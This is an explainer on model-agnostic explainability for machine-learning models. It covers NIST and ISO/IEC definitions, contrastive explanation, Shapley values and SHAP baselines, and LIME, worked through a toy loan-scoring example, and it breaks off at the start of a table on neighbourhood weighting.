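# Model-agnostic explainability measures: faithfulness, cost and usefulness

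## What it means for an AI system's result to be explainable

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people the reasons for a system's outputs. Researchers had this aim before the term existed. MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most current systems learn from data instead, and a neural network with millions of learned weights has no such rules to list. Model-agnostic explanation methods avoid this problem because they don't examine the inside of a model and only need to send it inputs and read its outputs.

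### A loan decision

A small invented model makes the problem concrete. A lender scores each application as

score = 0.1 + 0.6·max(A,B) + 0.2·C

where A is a steady salary, B is savings and C is a record with no missed payments. Each takes the value 1 if the applicant has it and 0 otherwise, so max(A,B) equals 1 when the applicant has a salary, savings or both. The lender approves any score of 0.5 or above.

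| Salary (A) | Savings (B) | No missed payments (C) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Approve (Applicant One) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | Refuse (Applicant Two) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Refuse |

Even if the model is accurate, in that most people in Applicant Two's position would fail to repay, Two still receives only a refusal and perhaps the number 0.3. If a clerk overlooked Two's savings, the correct score is 0.9, but Two could not tell from the number that there was a mistake. Two cannot contest the decision without knowing which facts the lender relied on. Two also doesn't know what to change, and might spend a year taking care never to miss a payment when the score already gives full credit for that. Accuracy describes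 how the model performs on applicants in general, so it helps with none of these problems. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts accurate but opaque systems as undesirable and notes that people often need transparency to obtain redress for a wrong output.

A correct decision can come with a false explanation. If the lender tells Applicant One that the clean payment record secured the loan, the explanation is plausible but false, because the table shows that One would get the loan without it, at 0.7. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates decision accuracy (whether the system's judgement is right) from explanation accuracy (whether the stated reason is the real one).

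### Explainability, transparency and interpretability

Transparency concerns what the lender discloses about the system's data, design and known limitations. A model is interpretable, in the narrow sense, when a person can read directly how it gets from input to output, as with the loan formula. Explainability concerns an audience, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), an international technical specification, defines it as the property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour.

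A system can be transparent and explainable without being intelligible. A company could make a large neural network very transparent by publishing every weight, but nobody could understand the network by reading them. According to a March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification, millions of parameters do not usually amount to an intelligible structure. The network might still be explainable if a separate method supplies reasons that its audience can follow.

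The literature uses "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats them as the same thing. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, use interpretability for how easily a human can understand a model's decision-making and explainability for the provision of understandable reasons. NIST assigns "what happened" to transparency, "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability. The ISO/IEC specification instead places reasons under explainability, which it adopts as its umbrella term while acknowledging "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. The names of the scores also vary. Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found papers that use one term for different quantities and different terms for one quantity, so two papers that both report "robustness"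 may have measured different things.

"Black box" can mean two things. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a closed box is a system from which outsiders can obtain only outputs, while an opaque box is one that offers no intrinsic interpretability. A loan formula behind a web form is closed but would be understandable if disclosed, whereas a published neural network is open to inspection but still opaque. Model-agnostic methods work on both. They help with closed boxes because outsiders cannot inspect the model, and with opaque boxes because inspecting the model does not explain its results.

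### Who asks, and for what

Applicant Two, the person affected, wants to know what would change the outcome. Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation for this purpose should contain no false positives, meaning that if the applicant changes a listed feature, the output should change. It should probably also be short. A loan officer has to decide how far to rely on the score for a particular applicant, and may know something about the applicant that the model does not use. A developer wants to find faults, and might ask whether anyone intended the model to let savings completely replace a salary. An auditor or regulator needs an explanation that covers all the applicants the model will score, in some places because the law requires lenders to give reasons. Chen and colleagues expect someone vetting a risk model to want a more complete explanation and to accept that it will take long and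 careful reading.

One explanation will not serve all of these people. Two needs the list "salary or savings", but that list would not show the auditor how much weight the payment record carries. The explainer and the recipient may also want different things. Miller points out that an explainer may aim to create trust while the recipient aims to understand, and that a convincing but less likely explanation could then serve the explainer better than the true cause.

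### Four principles from NIST

Phillips and colleagues, writing for NIST, set out four principles for systems that someone intends or requires to be explainable. They do not hold that every AI system must be. The principles are one statement of what trustworthy AI asks for in this area:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
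- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

The requirement to give an explanation sets no standard of quality, so a system could meet it with nonsense. The meaningfulness principle requires that the explanation be intelligible, but not that it be true. The story about Applicant One's payment record meets both requirements, and only the accuracy principle rules it out. To illustrate knowledge limits, Phillips and colleagues describe a bird classifier that is given a picture of an apple and should answer that it found no bird. The loan formula has no such safeguard and would score a company the same way it scores a person, although "steady salary" means nothing for a company.

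The NIST report acknowledges that meaningfulness and accuracy also conflict with each other. As an example of justified brevity, it gives a tornado warning, which names the danger and tells people to act without explaining the meteorology. A fuller explanation would be more accurate, but fewer people might take shelter.

### What people look for in an explanation

Whether an explanation is meaningful depends largely on people, so Miller turned to the social sciences and surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition of a good explanation, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

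The main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually mean "Why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is the event that occurred and Q, the foil, is the one they expected. The right answer depends on the foil, which people often leave unstated. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. Applicant Two may likewise be asking "why a refusal rather than an approval?" or "why did Applicant One get a loan when I did not?" The same answer works for both questions: Applicant One has a salary and savings, and Applicant Two has neither. The payment record is not part of the answer because it is the same for both applicants.

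Explanations are also selective. People seldom expect to hear every cause and are content with one or two, which they pick with some bias. They prefer causes to statistics, so Two would not be satisfied to learn that most applicants with the same profile default without a reason for the pattern. Explanation is social as well, since the explainer fits it to what the other person already believes. Miller concludes that showing someone a list of causes is causal attribution but not yet explanation.

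Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every why-question implies a foil, because a curious person may only want to know how a fact came about. His evidence also concerns how people explain things to each other. It is reasonable to infer that they want the same from a loan model, and Miller supports this by arguing that people give human-like traits to artificial agents, but he did not test this in his survey.

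Obtaining the foil is also a practical difficulty for software. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues for using the decision-maker's own reasoning as the foil, so that the explanation addresses the gap in that reasoning. It also warns against confusing contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, which look for a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The two differ when there are several possible outcomes, but they are harder to tell apart when the only outcomes are approval and refusal. This is one reason loan examples make the matter look easier than it is.

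### Explaining a model through queries alone

Post-hoc methods explain a model that has already been trained, rather than building a readable model from the start. They may look inside the model, but model-agnostic methods do not. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, all model-agnostic methods sample data, change it, get the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate the results. For Applicant One, such a method might set the salary to 0 and get a prediction of 0.9, then set the savings to 0 as well and get 0.3.

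A local explanation concerns one output, such as Two's 0.3. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a population of inputs. For the loan model, it could be the sentence "the lender approves anyone with a salary or savings".

Most models offer no way to switch a feature off, so a method that measures a feature's contribution must replace its value with one from a baseline, a reference input or distribution of inputs that represents the feature's absence. The choice of baseline changes the explanation. Compared with a baseline applicant who has nothing and scores 0.1, Applicant Two differs only in having a clean record, which adds 0.2 to the score. Compared with Applicant One, Two lacks a salary and savings, which together lower the score by 0.6, and both explanations are true of the same refusal. The baseline is much like Miller's foil, except that an analyst usually chooses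 it without asking the applicant.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued for keeping the explanation separate from the model. Developers can then use whatever model predicts best, and replace it later without teaching users a new kind of explanation. They can choose the form of the explanation to suit its reader. They can also explain a model in terms it does not use, for instance in words when the model works on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). They can apply the same procedure to two rival models, however different inside, and get comparable explanations.

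Comparison matters because many models often fit the same data almost equally well. Together, these models are called the Rashomon set. Suppose every past applicant with savings also had a salary. Then 0.1 + 0.6·A + 0.2·C fits the lender's records exactly as well as the original formula. For a new applicant with savings, a clean record and no salary, the original gives 0.9 and the alternative gives 0.3. A correct explanation of either model may still be a poor guide to who repays loans.

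Using queries also means the lender doesn't have to disclose proprietary code, but this protection is only partial. Phillips and colleagues warn that many explanations combined can reveal information that a single one does not, and eight queries are enough to reconstruct the whole loan table.

The main drawback of relying on queries is that they do not reveal the mechanism. When A and B are each 0 or 1, A + B − A·B always equals max(A,B), so no set of queries using those values could show which expression the lender's code contains. This hardly matters to Applicant Two, but it may matter to a developer who plans to replace the yes-or-no entries with amounts of money, because the two expressions can then give different answers. Under the NIST principles, queries can support a claim about the reason for an output but cannot establish the process that produced it.

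Methods that query only a sample of inputs can also be unreliable, because their results can change from one sample to the next. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, lists this among the disadvantages of the approach. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that local explanations of a flexible model may be inconsistent with one another. In the loan model, for example, removing Applicant One's salary changes nothing because the savings remain, while removing the salary of an applicant with no savings and a clean record cuts the score from 0.9 to 0.3. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that where law or ethics calls for an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable however well someone explains it afterwards.

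### Faithfulness, cost and usefulness

Nearly every dispute over these methods involves the faithfulness, cost and usefulness of explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Cost is the computation needed to produce the explanation. For query-based methods, this is mainly the number of model evaluations, and a limit on that number is called the query budget. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task, which researchers can measure only by having people do the task.

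Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off between capturing a model's behaviour accurately and keeping the explanation simple enough to understand. Greater accuracy usually takes more queries too. The loan model avoids this trade-off because it has only three yes-or-no features, so its completely faithful table takes eight evaluations and fits on a page. With thirty such features, the table would need more than a billion rows.

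## The view that an explanation should share out the prediction among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its part in an output. For a model with thirty features, the result is a list of thirty numbers, which most people can read. Some researchers add that the numbers should sum to the whole output and divide it fairly. They use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, call it the "de facto standard" for explaining opaque systems.

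### Dividing Applicant One's score

Applicant One, who has a salary, savings and a clean payment record, scores 0.9. An applicant with none of these, whose three features are all set to zero, scores 0.1. If the second applicant is the baseline, the explanation divides the difference of 0.8 among the three features.

Removing one feature at a time and noting how far the score falls can miss the contribution of features that substitute for each other. Removing the payment record lowers One's score by 0.2. Removing only the salary or only the savings leaves the score unchanged, because the other remains. The three drops add up to only 0.2, and salary and savings get no credit, although the lender would refuse One if both were removed.

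Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, found that earlier general-purpose methods can miss inputs that matter because they hide only one value at a time. Their example was the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if either part is true. Hiding either 1 leaves the answer unchanged, so these methods assign no importance to either value.

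Adding features to the baseline one by one does account for the full 0.8, but the result depends on the order. Whichever of salary and savings comes first adds 0.6, and the other adds nothing. Nothing in the application favours either order, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders.

| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
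| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **0.3** | **0.2** |

Salary adds 0.6 in the three orders where it comes before savings and nothing in the other three, so it adds 0.3 on average. The three averages sum to 0.8, as they should.

For n features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

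where the sum runs over every group S of features that does not include feature i. The quantity v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the applicant's values, so the second bracket is the difference that feature i makes on joining S. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For salary, the four possible groups are the empty one, {B}, {C} and {B, C}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Salary adds 0.6 to the empty group and to {C}, and nothing to the other two, so its value is 0.6/3 + 0.6/6 = 0.3.

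### Why the division has only one answer

An average over orders looks like one reasonable compromise among many. The main argument for it is a theorem from Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, wanted to put a number on what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. He proved that three simple conditions leave only one possible answer. Later authors usually split one of his conditions into efficiency and null player and list four, written here with N for the set of all features:

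- *Efficiency*: the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output. In symbols, Σφᵢ = v(N) − v(∅).
- *Symmetry*: two features that always make the same difference get the same number. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- *Null player*, or dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
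- *Additivity*: if an output is the sum of two parts, a feature's number for the whole is the sum of its numbers for the parts. In symbols, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

In the loan example, the four conditions determine the attributions without the formula. By additivity, the analyst can explain 0.6·max(A,B) and 0.2·C separately. The payment record is a null player in the first part, so it gets nothing there. Salary and savings are interchangeable, so they must split the 0.6 equally. In the second part, salary and savings are null players, so the payment record gets all of the 0.2. The attributions are therefore 0.3 for salary, 0.3 for savings and 0.2 for the payment record.

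The same reasoning works for any model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave each group of features an interaction, meaning the part of the group's joint effect that its smaller groups do not already explain, and shared it equally among the group's members. They proved that this always gives the Shapley value. For Applicant One, salary alone, savings alone and the pair together are each worth 0.6, so the pair's interaction is −0.6. Salary gets its own 0.6 plus half of the interaction, which is 0.3 again.

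All the conditions are necessary for the result. Always adding the features in the order A, B, C would give them 0.6, 0 and 0.2, and would satisfy every condition except symmetry. Giving an equal share to every feature that makes any difference would give each of the three about 0.27, and would satisfy every condition except additivity.

Additivity is the hardest of the four to defend as a matter of fairness, and a common argument for it is practical. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the textbook chapter *Shapley Values* points out that additivity lets an analyst explain each tree separately and average the results. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes game theorists who found the condition "not nearly so innocent as the other two", and shows that it suits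 some models better than others. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is what most people would expect. In a model that multiplies independent features whose averages are zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, however large or small its value. An equal split is defensible, since the product averages zero unless all the values are known, but it tells the reader little about the individual features.

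### From games to SHAP

Statisticians adopted the Shapley value before machine learning researchers. They used it to divide a regression model's overall fit among its predictors, which meant refitting the model on many subsets of them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to single predictions. An earlier version of their method also retrained the classifier for each subset, but the 2010 version kept one trained model and averaged its outputs over the possible values of the hidden features. For "1 OR 1", this version gives each value a contribution of 1/8. The expression is true in three of the four possible cases, so the average output is 3/4 when both values are hidden, and the two values split the remaining 1/4 equally.

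According to *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a chapter of another textbook, wide adoption came only after Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explained a prediction as a starting value plus one number for each feature present. For Applicant One this is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. They named three properties that such explanations should have. *Local accuracy* means that the sum equals the model's output. *Missingness* means that absent features get zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number does not fall.

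Lundberg and Lee concluded that only Shapley values have all three properties, so any other method of this form must violate local accuracy or consistency. But their proof left out symmetry, which they claimed did not need to be a separate condition. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed that it does, because adding features in one fixed order satisfies all three properties but gives different numbers from the Shapley value. The theorem holds once symmetry is added back as a condition.

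### What it means to remove a feature

The formula uses a value v(S) for every group S of features, including groups that leave some features out, so the analyst must choose replacement values for the absent ones. There are three main ways to choose them in the literature. In the formulas below, f is the model, x is the applicant, and z is another applicant drawn at random from a population.

- *Fixed baseline*: absent features take their values from one reference applicant b. Then v(S) = f(x on S, b elsewhere).
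- *Interventional*, or marginal: absent features take their values from random applicants, whatever values the known features have. Then v(S) = E[f(x on S, z elsewhere)].
- *Conditional*: absent features take their values only from applicants who match x on the known features. Then v(S) = E[f(z) | z = x on S].

The interventional and conditional versions agree when features are independent. To see how they can differ, suppose that half of all applicants have both salary and savings, the other half have neither, and half have a clean record, independently of the other two features. The average score is then 0.5, so these two versions divide 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 among the features for Applicant One, while the all-zero baseline divides 0.8. The table also covers a second formula, 0.1 + 0.6·A + 0.2·C, which ignores savings but gives every applicant in this population the same score as the original.

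| How features are removed | Original formula (A, B, C) | Formula without savings (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero baseline | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6, 0, 0.2 |
| Interventional | 0.15, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.3, 0, 0.1 |
| Conditional | 0.15, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.1 |

Replacing the all-zero baseline with the population halves every number for the original formula, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. The interventional and conditional versions give the same numbers because either a salary or savings is enough to produce the 0.6.

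The two versions give different results for the second formula. The interventional version assigns savings a value of zero because the formula does not use them. The conditional version assigns savings 0.15 because knowing that an applicant has savings lets one infer a salary, which raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.8. The conditional values are the same for both formulas because the formulas produce matching scores for every applicant in the population. The interventional version also scores invented applicants, such as one with savings and no salary, for whom the formulas produce different scores.

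Another variant, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method, treats every combination of feature values as equally likely, so it assumes that a quarter of applicants have savings and no salary. The average score under the original formula then becomes 0.65, and Applicant One's values are 0.075, 0.075 and 0.1.

Researchers have argued for both the interventional and the conditional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, hold that the interventional version is the correct way to drop a feature. They rely on the causal distinction between seeing and doing. Observing that someone has savings is evidence that they have a salary, but entering "savings" into the model does not give them one. They conclude that an explanation of the model should describe the effect of changing its inputs. By contrast, *shapr* (2025), a paper about software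 for computing conditional values, warns that interventional values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other, partly because they rely on implausible combinations of inputs. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly argues that the baseline and interventional versions overemphasise a model's algebra at the expense of the statistical structure. The two formulas in the table differ only in their algebra, and the two sides disagree about whether an explanation should reveal that difference.

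A practical disadvantage of the conditional version is that the analyst usually has to estimate how the features depend on one another, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges. Errors in this estimate cause errors in the explanation, even if the analyst can query the model perfectly.

The software adds to the confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional version, but they simplified the calculation by assuming that features were independent, which in effect gives interventional values. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, report that Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, typically computes the interventional version, as does TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for models made of decision trees. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation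 was conceptually better than the definition, and that later attempts to "improve" it by bringing it closer to the definition were a mistake.

Even "interventional" has more than one meaning. In the sense above, the intervention changes only the model's inputs and ignores causal relationships in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that accounts for those relationships and calls it "causal" to avoid confusion, but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a baseline that follows the causal structure of the data. Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry requirement and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If having a salary leads applicants to have savings, their conditional version would assign the whole 0.3 to salary and nothing to savings. Readers therefore need to know which version produced a given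 SHAP value.

### From one applicant to all of them

A Shapley value is a local explanation, since it concerns one applicant's score. To get a global one, analysts calculate the values for many applicants and average them. The usual score, mean absolute SHAP, ignores the signs:

global importance of feature i = average over applicants of |φᵢ|

In the population above, under the original formula, salary has an interventional value of 0.15 for applicants who have both salary and savings and −0.15 for those who have neither. The payment record gets 0.1 or −0.1. The mean absolute scores are therefore 0.15 each for salary and savings and 0.1 for the record, so the record ranks last.

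Marzouk and colleagues study a different global score, which keeps the signs. In this example the signed averages are all zero, because the gains of applicants with a feature cancel the losses of those without it. Under the conditional version, they are zero for any model if the analyst averages over the same population that supplies the missing values. A signed average is more informative with a fixed baseline. The all-zero baseline gives 0.15, 0.15 and 0.1, because no applicant scores below it and nothing cancels.

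Because the mean absolute score ignores signs, it does not show whether a feature raises or lowers outputs. It is also the same for a feature that moves everyone's score by 0.05 and one that moves a tenth of the scores by 0.5 and the rest not at all. An auditor looking for harm to a small group would want to see the individual values before averaging them. The global score also depends on how features are removed. For the formula without savings, the global importance of savings is zero in the interventional version and 0.15 in the conditional version.

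### The objection that the axioms do not choose the game

Shapley's uniqueness theorem shows how to divide the proceeds of a game in which v(S) is already fixed for every group. A model does not come with such a game. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that because researchers have built many different games from the same model, with very different results, the theorem is no longer a meaningful argument for any particular method. It justifies each row of the table above equally well.

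They also show that a condition can hold for the game and fail for the model. The conditional version satisfies the null player condition as a statement about v, because learning about savings changes the expected score. But most people would take the condition to mean that a feature the model doesn't use gets zero, and the conditional version violates it in that sense. In one of their examples, the model outputs y² and doesn't use the other feature, x. The input has x = 5 and y = 5, both rare values that occur only together. The output of 25 is 22.5 above the average, and the conditional version gives x half of that difference.

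Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients, and the trained model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional values calculated from the training data also gave credit to the other seven, while a fixed baseline gave them zero. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical values. The noise made each patient's measurements unique, so any single feature identified the patient, and whichever feature came first in an order received all the credit. Treating nearby values as matches reduces the problem, but the analyst then has to decide how close two values must be to count as a match.

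The interventional version also has problems, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two a "catch-22". Interventional values depend on how the model behaves on combinations of inputs that may never occur, while conditional values require extra modelling and depend on which columns the analyst counts as features.

A small example shows the second problem. Suppose a different lender gives a score of 1 to applicants with both a salary and a clean record and 0 to everyone else, and that half of all applicants have each feature, independently. The average score is 0.25, so a successful applicant's explanation divides the remaining 0.75 equally, giving each feature 0.375. The analyst then adds a savings column that always matches the salary column. No applicant's score changes, but under the conditional version the clean record's share rises to about 0.42, while salary and savings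 get about 0.17 each. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one of two matching columns were a sensitive characteristic, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model could report different results.

Fixing the baseline removes most, but not all, of this freedom. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that for a given baseline the Shapley value is the only method that meets a somewhat longer list of conditions. But for features that can take any numerical value, a slightly different list leads to *integrated gradients*, which changes all the features gradually and together instead of switching them one at a time. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley value divides the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs. Both lists of conditions are reasonable, so the analyst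 still has to choose between the two methods.

### The reply that the baseline should match the question

Defenders of attribution can accept all this and treat the freedom to choose a baseline as useful, because that choice amounts to choosing Miller's foil. Kumar and colleagues cite Merrick and Taly, who read Shapley values as an answer to the question "why this output rather than the output for that reference case?" On this reading, Shapley values computed with two baselines can differ without contradicting each other, because they compare the output with different reference cases.

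With the all-zero baseline, Applicant Two's attributions are 0 for salary, 0 for savings and 0.2 for the payment record, which few refused applicants would want to know. With Applicant One as the baseline, they are −0.3 for the missing salary, −0.3 for the missing savings and 0 for the payment record, which show where Applicant Two fell short.

Sundararajan and Najmi, who raised the objection, also recommend that the explanation for a rejected loan applicant use a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then get zero, and the whole difference in prediction is shared among features the applicant could do something about.

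The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses the example of a model trained to predict the sex of penguins. The model gave one male penguin a probability of only 0.21 of being female. Several features contributed to this low figure when the penguin was compared with penguins of all species, but body weight was the main reason when it was compared with its own species. The second comparison also involves fewer unrealistic mixtures of features, and the chapter advises analysts to choose a meaningful reference group.

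This reasoning also helps in choosing between the interventional and conditional versions. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's formula uses a forbidden feature needs the interventional version, because it gives zero to any feature the formula doesn't use. Another auditor may suspect that permitted features are substituting for a forbidden one, as in redlining, where lenders refused loans by neighbourhood as a substitute for race. Kumar and colleagues note that the conditional version can help to detect such substitutes, because it gives credit to any feature that carries information about the ones the model uses. The 0.15 it gives to savings, which the formula doesn't use, would therefore be a false alarm for the first auditor but a useful finding for the second.

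Some common defaults do badly by this standard. Comparing a score of 0.9 with the population average explains why it is 0.9 rather than 0.5, but no applicant in the example scores 0.5, since the possible scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Kumar and colleagues point out that, more generally, the average output may be one that nobody with a reasonable understanding of the situation would expect, which makes it a strange basis for comparison.

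Sundararajan and Najmi admit that choosing a baseline to suit the question places an extra burden on the people who choose it and on those who interpret the result. When no single reference case stands out, they suggest averaging over many, which brings back the interventional version. A lender may also choose whichever baseline makes the decision look best, and the axioms do not prevent this. An attribution should therefore come with its baseline and its method of removing features, since without them readers cannot tell which question it was calculated to answer.

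Even with a well-chosen baseline, the numbers are not a reliable guide to how an applicant could improve their score. Getting a salary would raise Applicant Two's score by 0.6, to 0.9, because either a salary or savings is enough for full credit. Yet the figure for salary is −0.3, which suggests a gain of only 0.3. That 0.3 is the average of the 0.6 and the zero that a salary would add for someone who already had savings, which Two does not.

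## The view that an explanation should describe how the model behaves around the case

On this view, an explanation is a short description of what the model does with inputs close to the case. It should be judged by how well it predicts the model's outputs there, not by whether it divides the score fairly among the features. Anyone who can query the model should be able to check it. For example, they can change one entry for Applicant Two and run the loan model again to confirm that a salary would raise the score by 0.6.

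Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, use the term "local fidelity" for how well an explanation matches the model's behavior around the case being explained. They accept that only a complete description of a model could be completely faithful, and nobody could read one for a complex model. A description that holds only near one input can be much shorter. It may also differ from a global description, because a feature that matters a lot near that input may hardly matter overall.

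Three well-known methods are based on this view. LIME describes the model's behavior around a case with a weighted sum, anchors describe it with an if-then rule, and counterfactual explanations give a nearby input that gets a different output.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works in five steps:

1. Describe the input in terms a person can understand, such as which words a text contains.
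2. Create many variations of it, for instance by deleting words at random.
3. Run the black box on each variation and record the output.
4. Give each variation a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Select a small number of features, K, and fit a weighted linear model to the outputs.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In general form, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

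Here f is the black box, g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, and Ω(g) is its complexity, such as the number of features it uses. L is the local error, which for linear models is

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where z is a variation, z′ is its readable description and D is a distance. The number σ, called the kernel width, controls how fast the weights fall with distance. According to the textbook chapter *LIME*, the software in practice minimises only the error, and the user controls complexity by choosing K.

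Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier got 94% of held-out posts right. The explanations, unlike the accuracy figure, showed that it relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested LIME's fidelity directly, using classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any product review, so the important words were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models, but weaker evidence for models that have no short linear description even locally.

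### The loan model as a weighted sum

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so an analyst can use all of them instead of sampling. With equal weights, the best linear fit is

g = 0.25 + 0.3·A + 0.3·B + 0.2·C

Its R², the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for, is about 0.71. It predicts 1.05 for Applicant One, where the model gives 0.9. It misses all eight scores by exactly 0.15, because a weighted sum cannot express that savings add nothing for someone who has a salary. Although its score predictions are rather poor, it predicts every decision correctly, because it puts every applicant on the correct side of the 0.5 threshold.

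The three coefficients happen to equal One's Shapley values under the all-zero baseline. The intercept is 0.25 instead of the baseline score of 0.1, so the total is too high.

Changing the number of terms shows how LIME trades simplicity against fidelity:

| Terms allowed | Best fit | R² | Prediction for One |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.5 + 0.3·A | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Two features | 0.35 + 0.3·A + 0.3·B | 0.58 | 0.95 |
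| Three features | 0.25 + 0.3·A + 0.3·B + 0.2·C | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| Three features and a product | 0.1 + 0.6·A + 0.6·B − 0.6·A·B + 0.2·C | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The last row is exact, but the reader has to work out that the −0.6 cancels one of the two gains. The first row uses salary but could equally well have used savings, and the reader cannot tell that from the row. The two-feature fit is worse overall than the three-feature fit but closer to One's real score, so a better fit across a neighbourhood does not guarantee better accuracy at its centre.

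Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME systematically fails to reproduce the black box's output for the input being explained. Their method forces the explanation to match the black box on that input and limits the number of features. If we force a match for Applicant One and keep the intercept, the formula becomes 0.325 + 0.225·A + 0.225·B + 0.125·C. This correctly predicts 0.9, but R² drops to 0.64, and the payment record, which is always worth 0.2, now appears to be worth 0.125.

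The experiments showed the same trade-off. LIME sometimes had lower error over the neighbourhood, which Koriche and colleagues attribute to LIME not having to match the model's output at the case itself. Their explanations consistently had lower relevance error, which measures how much the model's output varies among inputs that the explanation scores the same as the case.

### How wide the neighbourhood should be

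Equal weights give Applicants One and Two the same formula, so that fit is not local at all. Suppose instead that each feature on which an input differs from the applicant divides its weight by four. The coefficients then separate, and they separate further as the neighbourhood shrinks:

| Weighting | Applicant One (A, B, C) | Applicant Two (A, B, C) |
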